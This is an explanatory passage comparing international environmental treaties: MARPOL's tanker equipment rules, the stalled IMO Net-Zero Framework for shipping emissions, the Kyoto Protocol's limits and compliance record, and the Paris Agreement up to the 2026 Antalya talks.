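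*Regime design matters* (Mitchell 1994), a study in the journal *International Organization*, compares the two kinds of rule within the same treaty. Both applied to the same countries over the same years, and tanker owners had a financial reason to break both. This makes the comparison cleaner than economists' comparisons for sulphur, where the countries inside a treaty differed from those outside it. Mitchell found "dramatically higher" compliance with the equipment rules. By the early 1990s, more than nine in ten of the tankers required to have the equipment had it.

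The treaty probably deserves credit for the segregated tanks, since owners had no other reason to spend $5 million on them. It deserves less credit for crude oil washing, which saves cargo and so partly pays for itself. The two rules differed in cost, visibility, penalties and who had to act, so comparing them in this one case cannot show which difference mattered most.

Mitchell credits the equipment rules with making violations visible and penalties credible, using existing inspectors and institutions, and preventing violations instead of punishing them afterwards. A tanker that makes ten voyages a year for 25 years gives its captains 250 chances to dump oil at night, but its owner can leave out the segregated tanks only when the ship is built, and only if several other companies cooperate. Few shipyards can build a large tanker. A classification society, a private body that certifies a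 ship's construction, has to approve the design, and insurers want to see its certificate. People who propose similar rules for the computer chips used in AI are assuming that the chip supply chain is concentrated in equally few companies.

Port inspectors can also see whether a tanker has the required equipment, and the port state may detain one that lacks it, without waiting for the flag state to act. Detention can cost the owner tens of thousands of dollars a day in lost earnings, even if no court imposes a fine. MARPOL requires its parties to treat ships from non-member countries no more favourably than their own. An owner therefore gains little by registering in a country that has not joined, just as a CFC maker gained little by moving to a country outside the Montreal Protocol.

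Equipment works less well when a crew has to choose to use it. Segregated tanks leave the crew no oily ballast to dump, but a crew can bypass the separator that treats oily waste water from the engine room. Ships must pass this water through the separator before discharging it. *Oily Water Pollution Prosecutions Continue*, by the law firm Blank Rome, describes the case of the bulk carrier *Longshore*, whose manager and chief engineer pleaded guilty to keeping false records about waste that had bypassed the separator. The manager agreed to pay $1.1 million.

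### A fuel standard with a price

Ships emit about 3 per cent of the world's greenhouse gases. In 2023 the IMO's members set a goal of net-zero emissions by or around 2050, and in April 2025 they approved a draft plan for reaching it, the Net-Zero Framework. The framework would become part of MARPOL and apply to ocean-going ships above 5,000 gross tonnage, which produce more than 85 per cent of shipping's emissions, according to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026).

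The framework limits the greenhouse gases that a ship emits per unit of energy it uses, counting emissions from making the fuel as well as burning it. It sets a looser and a stricter target for each year, which in 2028 are 4 and 17 per cent below the 2008 average. A ship that misses a target must buy "remedial units", at $380 for each tonne of emissions above the looser target and $100 for each tonne between the two.

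Suppose a ship uses fuel as dirty as the 2008 average and emits 100 tonnes. For the same energy, the looser target allows 96 tonnes and the stricter one 83. The ship pays $380 a tonne on the 4 tonnes above the looser target and $100 a tonne on the 13 tonnes between the two targets. The total is $2,820, or about $28 per tonne emitted. By 2035 the targets require cuts of 30 and 43 per cent, so at the same prices the bill would be $12,700. A ship that beats the stricter target earns surplus units that it can sell. The money from remedial units goes into a fund that rewards ships using very clean fuels and helps developing countries clean up their shipping.

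Amending MARPOL in this way needs the votes of two-thirds of the parties taking part, but parliaments do not have to ratify the change. An adopted amendment takes effect after a set period unless enough parties object. According to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025), states with more than half of the world's registered tonnage can overturn a vote by objecting. Port enforcement would then apply even to ships from countries that had voted no. A government that disliked the framework could not stay out of it, as the United States stayed out of Kyoto, and so had a strong reason to block the framework before adoption.

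### The vote to postpone

In April 2025, 63 countries voted for the draft and 16 against (Schuler, *Industry Voices Disappointment and Concern*, 2025). The United States had walked out of the talks. In August, its government called the plan "a global carbon tax on Americans" (Bloomberg Tax, *Trump Administration Slams UN Climate Framework as a Carbon Tax*, 2025) and argued that it would favour China by requiring expensive fuels that nobody made at scale.

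Most people expected adoption in October to be a formality. *US blocks a global fee on shipping emissions as international meeting ends* (WTOP News, 2025) reports that before and during the meeting, the United States threatened tariffs, visa restrictions and port fees against countries that supported the framework. Delegates from many developing countries described the pressure as "bullying". On 17 October, countries voted 57 to 49, on a Saudi motion, to put off the decision for a year.

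The threats probably changed the result, but they weren't the only cause. Some governments might have hesitated anyway, because adoption would have made the framework law, whereas approving the draft in April had committed them to nothing. Greece, Cyprus and Malta, which have large shipping interests, had threatened to break with the rest of the European Union. Many countries that had not declared a position voted for the delay, and supporters feared falling short of a convincing majority. If everyone who voted to postpone had voted against adoption, the framework would have had 49 votes out of 106, well below the 71 it needed.

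The year's delay did not produce a compromise. In March 2026 the United States asked the IMO to drop the framework and allow every type of fuel, according to National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026). The session that ended on 1 May was split between two blocs of similar size, and the State Department listed Saudi Arabia, Liberia, Panama and Argentina among the partners that wanted to consider alternatives (Schuler, *IMO Climate Talks Stay Alive as Carbon Plan Survives U.S. Pushback*, 2026). In September, observers estimated that at least two-thirds of states still favoured a central system of charges and rewards.

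That support was not enough when delegates met in London from 30 November to 4 December 2026. They did not reopen the session that was supposed to adopt the framework. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports that the IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, said forcing a decision at the expense of unity could complicate implementation later. American officials had again threatened sanctions, this time on the ships and cargo of states that supported the framework, according to *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (The Maritime Executive, 2026).

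The meeting produced a three-page outline for a new legal text. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), the outline replaces the two targets with a single one that would split in two at an unspecified later date. It also lets companies invest in clean-shipping projects instead of paying into the fund, an idea from a group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq. Because those investments could earn a return, a company might profit from missing its target. Talks resume in April 2027, and under the outline ships would not have to comply before 2030.

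Shipping cut its emissions per unit of transport by 33.1 per cent between 2008 and 2025 without a carbon price. Most of the cut came from more efficient ships and sailing, not from new fuels. Oil made up 91.7 per cent of the 221 million tonnes of fuel that more than 30,000 ships reported burning in 2025, and biofuels made up 1.2 per cent, according to Libnanews' *L’OMI reporte la décision sur un prix mondial du carbone* (2026).

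### Same ports, different results

Port enforcement of a carbon price is untested because governments have not yet given ports one to enforce. Ports already have enforcement powers. Singapore's *Prevention of Pollution of the Sea (Air) Regulations 2022* (2022), for example, lets inspectors stop a ship from sailing until it has a valid air pollution certificate. In 2011 the IMO set energy-efficiency standards for the design of new ships, which ports check by certificate much as they do for tankers.

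The clearest difference is that the United States used its market in the 1970s to push other countries towards a stricter rule, and used it in 2025 and 2026 to block one. The ten-country example shows why such pressure works. Each of the six members of the stable treaty gains only 0.5 from it. If an outsider could impose a loss of 0.6 on each country for being a member, any member would do better to leave, and the treaty would collapse. No outsider in that model would want this, because outsiders gain most from the treaty. But an oil exporter can expect to lose more than it gains from a treaty against oil fuels. Such threats also put little burden on the country making them, which has to carry them out only if they fail.

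Segregated tanks cost tanker owners money but left the oil trade intact. A tight fuel standard would eventually end the sale of oil to ships, so oil-producing states have joined some shipowners in opposing it. Opponents of segregated tanks also faced the American plan for double hulls, which they liked even less, while opponents of the framework could hold out for delay.

Carbon is also harder to inspect. An inspector can see a ballast tank or an engine that can burn methanol. But methanol made from coal causes far more emissions than methanol made with renewable electricity, and the two are the same liquid. A ship whose engine takes either fuel can go back to burning oil. As with the old discharge limits, inspecting the equipment would not show whether a ship complied, so the framework would depend on certificates that trace each batch of fuel to its source. Its advantage over those limits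 is that ships already report how much fuel they burn, and suppliers keep records of what they sell.

Industry's views do not explain the difference. Shipping companies mostly opposed segregated tanks, which became compulsory anyway. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents over 80 per cent of the world's merchant fleet, supported the framework, and container lines had already spent $150 billion on ships designed to run on green fuels. DuPont's support helped the Montreal Protocol because the American government was already willing to act, but the shipowners who supported the framework had no similar backing in Washington.

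Shipowners have a reason to want a global rule, because regional ones already apply to them. Since 2024 the EU has included shipping in its carbon market, charging for all emissions on voyages between EU ports and half of emissions on voyages between an EU port and a port elsewhere. German shipowners complain that this puts them at a disadvantage, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Kein verschärftes Klimaschutz-Regelwerk für die Schifffahrt* (2026), and the Chamber wants an IMO measure to replace such charges. If more ports adopted regional charges, opponents of the framework would face an alternative they might like less, as opponents of segregated tanks did in the 1970s.

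## The Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 was the first treaty to put binding limits on the greenhouse gases of whole countries. The United States never ratified it, Canada withdrew, and developing countries had no limits. The 36 countries that remained bound by limits all complied in the first period, from 2008 to 2012. Economists still disagree about whether those countries would have emitted more without the treaty.

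### From Rio to Kyoto

In 1990 the European Community promised to hold its carbon dioxide emissions in 2000 to their 1990 level. *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol* (Barrett, 1998) reports that the European Commission proposed a carbon tax that would probably have been enough to meet this target, starting at the equivalent of $3 a barrel of oil and rising to $10. In May 1992 the Community exempted its main energy-using industries and made the tax conditional on other rich countries, especially the United States and Japan, adopting the same tax. They refused, and the Community dropped it.

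European governments also wanted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, then in its last weeks of negotiation, to set a date for stabilising emissions, but the United States would not agree. More than 150 countries signed the convention at the Rio Earth Summit in June 1992. Industrial countries agreed to adopt policies "with the aim of returning" to their 1990 emissions, but none had to reach a specific level by a specific date. Barrett thinks this is why so many countries ratified it so quickly.

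When the parties first met, in Berlin in 1995, they agreed to negotiate emission limits with deadlines for industrial countries and none for developing ones. In Kyoto in December 1997, 38 industrial countries accepted limits, each set as a percentage of the country's emissions in a base year, usually 1990. The European Union had proposed a 15 per cent cut and settled for 8. The United States accepted a 7 per cent cut and Japan 6, while Russia and Ukraine only had to stay at their 1990 level and Australia could emit 8 per cent more. On average, the limits were about 5 per cent below 1990 levels. They applied to average emissions over the five years from 2008 to 2012, so a cold winter or one boom year would not put a country in breach. They covered six gases, weighted by warming effect.

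The EU's members divided their joint 8 per cent cut among themselves. Luxembourg agreed to cut its emissions by 28 per cent, while Portugal could raise its emissions by 27 per cent. An earlier draft would have let developing countries volunteer for limits, but negotiators removed the clause, apparently because China and India insisted.

### Trading emissions

Each country with a limit received one allowance for every tonne it could emit, and could sell the allowances it did not need. As in the American sulphur market, the aim was to make the cuts where they cost least. Barrett cites an estimate by economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer that, if every country met its limit at home, cutting the last ton of carbon would have cost rich countries $125. China, with no limit, would have cut nothing, although its first tons would have cost very little to cut. Spreading the same total cut over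 the whole world would have lowered the cost of the last ton to $11.

Countries could also earn credits by paying for projects that cut emissions elsewhere. The Clean Development Mechanism covered projects in developing countries. Those countries had no emissions limits, so someone had to estimate what a factory would have emitted without the project, and both buyer and seller gained from a high estimate. The worst case was HFC-23, a by-product of refrigerant manufacture. In his 2008 article Barrett cites a finding that factories could earn almost twice as much from credits for destroying HFC-23 as from selling the refrigerant itself, which gave them a reason to make more refrigerant. Paying for the destruction directly would have cost governments less than €100 million and saved €4.6 billion in credits.

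Unlike the Montreal Protocol, Kyoto did not ban trade with countries that stayed out. Its only way of encouraging countries to join was a threshold for taking effect: ratification by 55 countries, including enough industrial countries to account for 55 per cent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. Barrett noted in 1998 that this gives only the country whose ratification crosses the threshold a reason to join. A country that ratifies later changes nobody else's duties, so it gains nothing by joining.

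### Why the United States stayed out

In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution urging President Clinton not to agree to a treaty that would seriously harm the American economy, or that limited industrial countries' emissions without new commitments from developing countries in the same period. The resolution did not bind him, but a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate. As Sunstein points out, even the Montreal Protocol would have failed the second condition, because it gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. Clinton's government signed Kyoto in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, and Congress barred the EPA from spending money to carry it out. In March 2001 the Bush administration announced that it would not ratify the treaty.

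Sunstein attributes the American refusal to the country's expected costs and benefits. Nordhaus and Boyer estimated that Kyoto would have cost the United States $325 billion and brought it $12 billion in benefits (in 1990 dollars), whereas the EPA had estimated the ozone treaty's benefits at about 170 times its cost. Kyoto would have reduced warming by only 0.03°C by 2100, because it did not limit developing countries' growing emissions and cut rich countries' emissions only slightly below 1990 levels. Nordhaus and Boyer also expected warming to harm the United States less than most countries. They estimated that 2.5°C of warming would cost it 0.45 per cent of national income, compared with 4.93 per cent for India, and that Russia would gain.

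The cost estimate is open to challenge. If American companies could have bought emission cuts anywhere in the world, the cost to the United States would have fallen to $91 billion. The same change would have cut the world's costs from $217 billion to $59 billion, below the $96 billion that Nordhaus and Boyer expected the world to gain. The world would then have had a net gain, but the United States would still have lost. However, worldwide trading would have required limits for developing countries too.

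Experience in Europe also suggests that forecasters overestimated the costs. The climate policy scholar Michael Grubb, in *Why it's wrong to label the Kyoto Protocol a disaster*, puts the EU's cost of compliance at less than 0.1 per cent of its GDP, a quarter to a tenth of what many experts had predicted. However, the 2008 recession made compliance cheaper. Even if the $325 billion estimate for the United States was ten times too high, the cost would still have been nearly three times the $12 billion benefit.

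A mistake about benefits could have changed the conclusion. Sunstein acknowledges that a lower discount rate would raise the estimated benefits sharply, as would a greater risk of abrupt warming. Nordhaus and Boyer themselves estimated that a climate catastrophe would cost the United States about 22 per cent of its GDP. Peter Orszag and Terry Dinan, replying to Sunstein's article, thought that insurance against such a catastrophe was more likely to persuade Washington than his proposals. Another respondent, Daniel Magraw, doubted that cost-benefit analysis is a reliable guide or that governments base their decisions on it. The estimate also treats Kyoto as a single treaty, although its negotiators meant it to be the first of several, each stricter than the last. Sunstein does not think that a country's own costs and benefits should settle what it ought to do when its emissions harm others.

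### What it took to keep the others in

The United States had produced 36 per cent of the industrial countries' carbon dioxide in 1990, and Russia 17.5 per cent. The other countries' combined share was only 46.5 per cent, short of the 55 per cent threshold, so the American refusal gave Russia a veto. Japan and Canada also gained leverage, and before ratifying they insisted on generous credit for the carbon their forests absorb. Russia ratified in November 2004, and the protocol took effect the following February.

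Russia had little to lose by joining. Its industry had collapsed after 1990, so its emissions were already far below its limit. Barrett's figures for 2005, which exclude forests and land use, show how unevenly the limits fell:

| | Limit for 2008–2012, relative to base year | Emissions in 2005, relative to base year | Distance from limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 0% | −54.7% | 54.7 points below |
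| Russia | 0% | −28.7% | 28.7 points below |
| Britain | −12.5% | −14.8% | 2.3 points below |
| Japan | −6% | +6.9% | 12.9 points above |
| United States (not a party) | −7% | +16.3% | 23.3 points above |
| Canada | −6% | +25.3% | 31.3 points above |
| Spain | +15% | +53.3% | 38.3 points above |

Critics called the unused allowances of Russia and its neighbours "hot air". In 1998 Barrett estimated their effect on emissions, using forecasts for 2000. Russia would emit 406 million tonnes of carbon dioxide less than its limit without any effort. If the United States bought the spare allowances, it could exceed its own limit by the same amount. Both countries would comply, but their combined emissions would be 406 million tonnes higher than without the trade. Barrett thought that a smaller surplus would still have persuaded Russia to join, but that rich countries would have demanded looser limits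 for themselves if they had not expected to buy cheap allowances in the east.

### Canada leaves

The Canadian government that ratified the protocol never adopted the policies it needed to comply. By 2005 Canada's emissions were 31 percentage points above its limit, and the next government gave up on meeting it. In December 2011 Canada gave the required year's notice of withdrawal, just in time to leave before the first commitment period ended at the end of 2012. It justified leaving largely on the grounds that the United States was not taking part.

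Staying would not have hurt Canada much either, because the penalty for missing a limit had no force. Under rules that the parties agreed in 2001, a country that emitted 100 tonnes too much in the first period had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the second. But nobody had set the second period's limits. That country would help to negotiate its own, and could refuse to join unless the new limit was loose enough to absorb the 130 tonnes. If it missed its limit again, the extra cut would move to the next period. The protocol also required an amendment to make any penalty binding, and the parties never adopted one.

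The parties could also bar an offender from selling allowances. Barrett doubted that they would do this to a large trader, because shutting out a big seller would raise the price for every buyer, and shutting out a big buyer would lower it for every seller. The EU's threatened tariffs over American steel, by contrast, were aimed only at the offender. The compliance committee did suspend small countries, such as Greece in 2008, for faulty emissions reporting. An offender could appeal to the full meeting of parties, which could overturn a ruling by a three-quarters vote, according to the Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *The Treaty Compliance Challenge*. The system's designers had wanted experts to apply fixed rules at a distance from politics. *The Desirability of Depoliticization* (Huggins, 2015) concludes that they only partly achieved this.

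Grubb sees Canada's withdrawal as a sign that international law matters, because a government that disliked the treaty still followed its rules for leaving. This is a fair point about compliance, but the treaty imposed no penalty for withdrawing. Barrett had asked in 1998 what would stop a party from withdrawing if it found its emissions limit too expensive.

### Every limit met

Final data for the first period came out at the end of 2015. Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol*, found that all 36 remaining countries had complied. Nine of them, including Japan, Spain and Austria, had emitted more than their limits and covered the excess with allowances and credits from abroad. The excess was only about 1 per cent of the emissions subject to the limits.

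The 36 countries together beat their combined limit by 2.4 billion tonnes a year, and hot air accounts for 2.2 billion of that. In the earlier *Ex-post evaluation of the Kyoto Protocol*, Morel and Shishlov (2014) calculated that the group's emissions had fallen by 24 per cent, against a combined target of 4 per cent. Cuts in the former communist countries equal to 18.5 per cent of base-year emissions had already happened by 1997, before any country had agreed to a limit. The recession also helped, as annual emissions from all developed countries, including the United States, fell by 1.5 billion tonnes between 2007 and 2009. Morel and Shishlov found that the group would have met its combined limit without further effort even if the United States and Canada had been included.

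So the protocol required only small cuts, and only from some countries. According to Climate Foresight's *Success or failure?*, world emissions rose 44 per cent from 1997 to 2012, mostly because of growth in developing countries. Barrett had concluded in 2008 that emissions would keep rising even if every country joined and complied. He also thought that five-year limits were too short to change investment, because a new coal plant lasts 40 or 50 years and its owner could not know what the limits would be after 2012.

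Compliance is also a poor measure of effort, because it is judged against a country's own past emissions. Britain's carbon dioxide emissions fell by 7 per cent between 1990 and 1995 without a serious climate policy, as power companies switched to gas. Emissions in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden rose by 4 to 15 per cent over the same years, although all five had introduced carbon taxes.

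### Emissions without the treaty

Almer and Winkler (2015), in *Analysing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies*, built synthetic controls for 15 Western countries with emissions limits. They left out eastern Europe, where the limits required no cuts. They built each control twice, once as a mix of countries without limits and once as a mix of American states. Synthetic Canada was about 65 per cent United States and 25 per cent Malta in the first version, and 73 per cent Nevada in the second. They also built controls for 19 countries or states without limits, and counted the gap between a member's emissions and its control's as significant only if it stood out more than the gaps for all 19.

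Almer and Winkler found only one significant reduction in all those countries and years, in Belgium in 2005, and it did not last. On average, the 15 countries emitted slightly more than their mixes. The results barely changed when Almer and Winkler dated the treaty from 1997 or 2004 instead of from each country's ratification. An earlier version of the study, *The Effect of Kyoto Emission Targets on Domestic CO2 Emissions* (Almer and Winkler 2012), had found a significant cut in Britain, but the later version did not.

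A lack of significant results is weak evidence here, because the test could miss very large effects. In 2010 France's emissions were 55 per cent above those of its mix of countries, which was about 60 per cent Singapore, and even that gap was not significant. Such a test could hardly detect a cut of 7 per cent in a single country. Mixes of American states fitted better before the treaty, but events in one state could distort the comparison. Synthetic Spain was 93 per cent Nevada, where a large coal plant closed at the end of 2005. Spain's emissions went from 7 per cent above the mix in 2005 to 26 per cent above it in 2006. Almer and Winkler repeated the exercise without Nevada and Delaware and still found no lasting reductions.

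Japan is the most informative case. Before the treaty, its emissions stayed within about 2 per cent of those of the mix of American states used for comparison. From 2002 to 2007, Japan's emissions were 1 to 4 per cent above the mix, so Kyoto probably did not cut emissions inside Japan in those years. However, Japan met its limit partly by paying for cuts abroad, which the study does not count.

Several other studies found reductions. Countries that already meant to cut emissions may have been more likely to ratify, so Aichele and Felbermayr (2011), in *What a Difference Kyoto Made*, used membership of the International Criminal Court to predict ratification. Both treaties worried governments that guard their sovereignty, and joining the court should not itself affect emissions. They found that Kyoto lowered emissions but may have sped up the decline of industry in member countries. A weakness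 of this method is that the countries that joined the court, many of them European, may have been greener in other ways. Kim, Tanaka and Matsuoka (2020), in *Environmental and economic effectiveness of the Kyoto Protocol*, compared members with similar non-members and also found lower emissions, along with lower GDP in the long run.

*The Kyoto protocol* (Maamoun, 2019) used a variant of the synthetic control method that estimates one effect for all members together, and found that their emissions were about 7 per cent lower than they would have been without the protocol. Pooling countries can reveal an effect that is hard to detect in any one of them. If each of 15 estimates is off by 20 points in a random direction, their average will typically be off by only about 5. Maamoun also argues, in Climate Foresight's *Yes, it was a success*, that an agreement that depends on joint action should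 be judged by what the group did.

Pooling does not remove errors that the members share. Almer and Winkler suspect that shared errors produced the cuts of 7 to 10 per cent found in earlier studies. Emissions were already flat in rich countries before 1997 but climbing in developing ones, so these studies have the same problem with trends as the studies of the sulphur protocols. Including eastern Europe makes the problem worse. When Almer and Winkler balanced the earlier trends, the effect disappeared.

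Grubb (2016), in *Kyoto Protocol Countries Achieved Full Compliance with Targets*, instead compares emissions with forecasts, and reports that emissions in the EU and Japan were at least 20 per cent below the central projections made after 1997. One set of forecasts from 1999 had western Europe's carbon dioxide emissions growing by between 12 and 55 per cent from 1990 to 2010, but they fell by about 10 per cent. Part of the gap is due to forecasting error, though, because the forecasters had not foreseen the recession.

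Overall, the evidence is consistent with the protocol having cut members' emissions by anywhere from nothing to about 10 per cent. The effect on world emissions was probably smaller because of leakage. Early models predicted that for every 100 tons members cut, emissions elsewhere would rise by 5 to 10 tons.

In 2012, in Doha, the parties agreed on a second commitment period, from 2013 to 2020. Japan and Russia declined new limits. The Doha amendment needed ratification by three-quarters of the parties and took effect on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered. AirClim (2025) would still like countries to return to binding limits that cover several years, but thinks this unlikely.

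## The Paris Agreement from Copenhagen to Antalya

Governments planned to agree on a successor to Kyoto's first round of limits at a UN conference in Copenhagen in December 2009, but the talks broke down. The agreement they reached in Paris six years later lets each country choose its own target, and nearly every country joined it. Forecasts of future warming have come down since then, though economists and political scientists disagree about how much the agreement contributed. World emissions have kept growing, the United States has left, and in November 2026 the parties' annual meeting in Antalya, Turkey, ended without a main text.

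### Why Copenhagen failed

The main dispute was over which countries the next treaty would bind. Developing countries wanted industrial countries to accept a second round of Kyoto limits. The United States would not accept binding limits unless China did too, since China had become the largest emitter. Japan, Russia and Canada did not want to continue under Kyoto without the United States and China. China and India refused binding limits because rich countries had caused most of the warming, and China also objected to international checks on its emissions. President Obama could offer little because the Senate had not passed the climate bill that the House of Representatives had approved in June 2009. He promised roughly what the bill would have delivered, a cut in US emissions of about 17 per cent from the 2005 level by 2020.

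The Danish hosts made matters worse when one of their drafts leaked in the first week and convinced many developing countries that rich ones were negotiating without them. Better chairing would have avoided that quarrel but could not have produced a treaty that both the United States and China would sign.

On the last day, the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa agreed on a short accord. It set a goal of keeping warming below 2°C and included a promise of $100 billion a year for poorer countries by 2020. Each country would write down its own target. Decisions at UN climate talks require consensus, and Bolivia, Venezuela, Sudan, Tuvalu and a few others objected, some to the accord's content and others to being handed a finished text by five countries. As a result, the conference could only "take note" of the accord rather than adopt it.

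Even so, countries that produced most of the world's emissions submitted pledges within months. A year later, in Cancún, the parties wrote the accord's main points into a formal decision over Bolivia's objection. Many of its principles later became key elements of the Paris Agreement (Business Standard, *Failure of COP31 talks exposes hard limits of climate cooperation*, 2026).

### What Paris requires

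Parties to the Paris Agreement aim to hold warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Each must submit a nationally determined contribution (NDC), the climate target it sets for itself. Every five years it must submit a new one that goes further than the last. Many developing countries set two targets, an unconditional one and a tougher one that depends on foreign money.

The Paris Agreement requires each country to set a target and adopt policies aimed at meeting it, but missing the target does not break the agreement. Countries must report their emissions and progress every two years, under common rules that replaced separate systems for rich and poor countries. Every five years, the parties assess their collective progress in a "global stocktake" that should inform their next pledges. The first took place in 2023, and the second is due in 2028. A committee of experts deals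 with countries that fail to report, but the agreement bars it from punishing them.

Much of this design addressed the difficulty of getting a climate treaty through the US Senate. Because the targets were not legally binding, Obama could join without the Senate's approval. On the final afternoon, American lawyers noticed that the text said rich countries "shall" make economy-wide cuts, which would have made the cuts a legal obligation. They had expected "should", and the French hosts changed the word as a technical correction.

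### The case for publicity and the case against

Supporters of this design expect publicity to do what penalties did in the Montreal Protocol. A government that chose its own target cannot complain that foreigners imposed it. Regular reports show voters, companies and other governments whether it is meeting that target, and the renewal of targets every five years gives them an occasion to ask for more. Nathaniel Keohane, the president of the Center for Climate and Energy Solutions, a think tank, made this case around 2021 in Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. He thought there were good signs the agreement was starting to work as intended.

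Shortly before the Paris conference, Barrett and Dannenberg used a game to test whether reviewing pledges increases contributions. Players could put poker chips into a common pot, and if the pot held enough, everybody avoided a "catastrophe" and received a large payout. Players knew only the range in which the required number lay, just as nobody knows exactly how much warming is too much. They first agreed on a goal for the pot and pledged their own contributions. In some groups, players also reviewed one another's pledges, as governments do under Paris. The review led players to set higher goals and pledge more, but they contributed barely more than players in groups without it.

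Suppose, in a made-up version of the game, that ten players would each lose 20 chips in a catastrophe. If they know that it takes exactly 150 chips to prevent it, each can give 15. A player who then holds back one chip loses 20, so nobody holds back. Now suppose that the number needed is equally likely to be anything from 101 to 200. Once the pot is in that range, each additional chip lowers the risk by one percentage point. That is worth 0.2 chips to the giver and 2 chips to the group, but the giver loses 1 chip by contributing it. The players are back in the prisoners' dilemma, and a public promise does not change that.

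A game played for chips leaves out elections, lawsuits and new technology, through which supporters of the Paris Agreement expect publicity to influence governments. But it does test the step their theory depends on, whether larger promises lead to larger efforts, and the players did not raise their efforts to match their larger promises.

*Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties* traces the weakness of climate treaties to the lack of a punishment that, like a tariff, hits only the offender. Pledges under Paris are on average deeper than Kyoto's limits, perhaps because governments think a big effort is more worthwhile when nearly every country takes part. But with so many members, hardly any country would make the whole effort fail by missing its own pledge, so the threat of collective failure doesn't deter individual countries.

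Using synthetic controls, the same paper finds no detectable effect of Kyoto or Paris. It does find a sharp fall in HFC emissions among members of the Kigali Amendment, which suggests that the method can detect real effects. But the comparison is not quite fair to Paris. Some of the countries that had to cut HFCs first, including the EU's members, already had their own laws limiting them. Synthetic controls also suit Paris badly, because almost every country has a pledge and any help the agreement gave in making solar panels cheaper also benefited countries outside it.

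Others doubt that free-riding is the main obstacle. Jessica Green, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, told Inside Climate News that the "first order problem" is the fossil fuel industry's hold on domestic politics. On her account, governments hold back because companies that would lose from climate policy fight it at home, whatever other countries do. The two explanations imply different remedies, since a penalty for outsiders would do little about lobbying, except where it gave exporters a reason to lobby for climate policy.

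### Late pledges, modest targets

The parties' pledges for 2035 were due in February 2025, with no penalty for lateness. Only 60 parties had submitted one by the end of September, according to Down To Earth's *New climate pledges fail to ‘move the needle’ on warming*. A year later, about two-thirds of all countries had. Among the G20 economies, Argentina, Saudi Arabia and the United States still had not, and only Mexico had strengthened its 2030 target, Mail & Guardian (2026) reports.

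The UN's climate secretariat added up the pledges of 154 countries in October 2026. If those countries meet them, world emissions will be 6 per cent lower in 2035, or 9 per cent lower if they also meet their conditional targets, according to Geo News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026). Limiting warming to 1.5°C would require a cut of about 60 per cent from the 2019 level, and keeping it below 2°C would require 37 per cent.

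The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimated a larger cut in the same month, 11 to 15 per cent by 2035, but measured it from 2025 rather than 2019. World emissions have grown by about 0.8 per cent a year, so they were roughly 5 per cent higher in 2025 than in 2019. A cut of 6 to 9 per cent from the 2019 level is therefore a cut of about 10 to 13 per cent from the 2025 level, which is close to UNEP's estimate.

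Countries can keep their promises without reducing their emissions. UNEP expects only six G20 members to meet their unconditional 2030 targets under current policies: China, India, Indonesia, Russia, South Africa and Turkey. India's target limits emissions relative to the size of its economy, so India can meet it while its total emissions rise, as UNEP expects them to. Countries that chose harder targets are more likely to miss them. Ranking countries by compliance would put India above most of Europe, which is one reason to doubt that publicity about compliance alone rewards effort.

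### The United States leaves again

President Trump took the United States out of Paris in November 2020, and President Biden rejoined three months later. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and it took effect on 27 January 2026, a year after the UN received notice. That month he also ordered the government to leave the 1992 framework convention, under which Paris was negotiated. Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026) described the administration in October as still "working to remove" the country from UN climate work. Leaving the convention would be harder to reverse, because only parties to it can belong to Paris. The Senate approved the convention in 1992, and American lawyers disagree about whether a future president would need a new Senate vote to rejoin it.

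The change in domestic policy did more to raise emissions than the withdrawal. Congress repealed most of the climate measures in Biden's 2022 Inflation Reduction Act, and the administration has rolled back rules on power stations, vehicles and methane, though courts are still hearing challenges to some of these changes. UNEP now expects American emissions in 2030 to be almost 0.9 billion tonnes higher than under the earlier policies, according to Common Dreams' *UN Report Shows How Killing Progress on Climate Pollution* (2026). The UN report's lead author, Anne Olhoff, says this is likely to add about a tenth of a degree of warming by 2100. In 2025 American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes, far more than any other country's, as demand for electricity grew and coal power recovered.

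The Paris Agreement gave the other parties no way to penalize the US exit, such as raising tariffs or withholding a benefit. A government that stayed in and ignored its pledge would have faced no penalty either, so leaving spared the United States little except reporting and criticism.

### Antalya

Turkey presided over COP31, the 31st annual conference, while Australia ran the negotiations, an unusual arrangement. Both wanted the conference to end with a political declaration, the Antalya Pact, which would have acknowledged that the world will pass 1.5°C of warming and called for electricity to supply 35 per cent of the energy consumers use by 2035. Talks ran two days past their scheduled end on 20 November and broke the record for the longest UN climate summit.

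| Issue | Supporters | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the move away from fossil fuels | EU, Britain, Panama, Marshall Islands | Saudi Arabia, Russia | Not in the final draft |
| Expanding carbon capture | Saudi Arabia | EU, Marshall Islands | In the draft, which failed |
| 35% electricity goal | Turkey | India and others | About 80 countries signed up outside the talks |
| A figure for adaptation money | Many developing countries | EU had ruled out new finance | $120 billion a year dropped from the draft |

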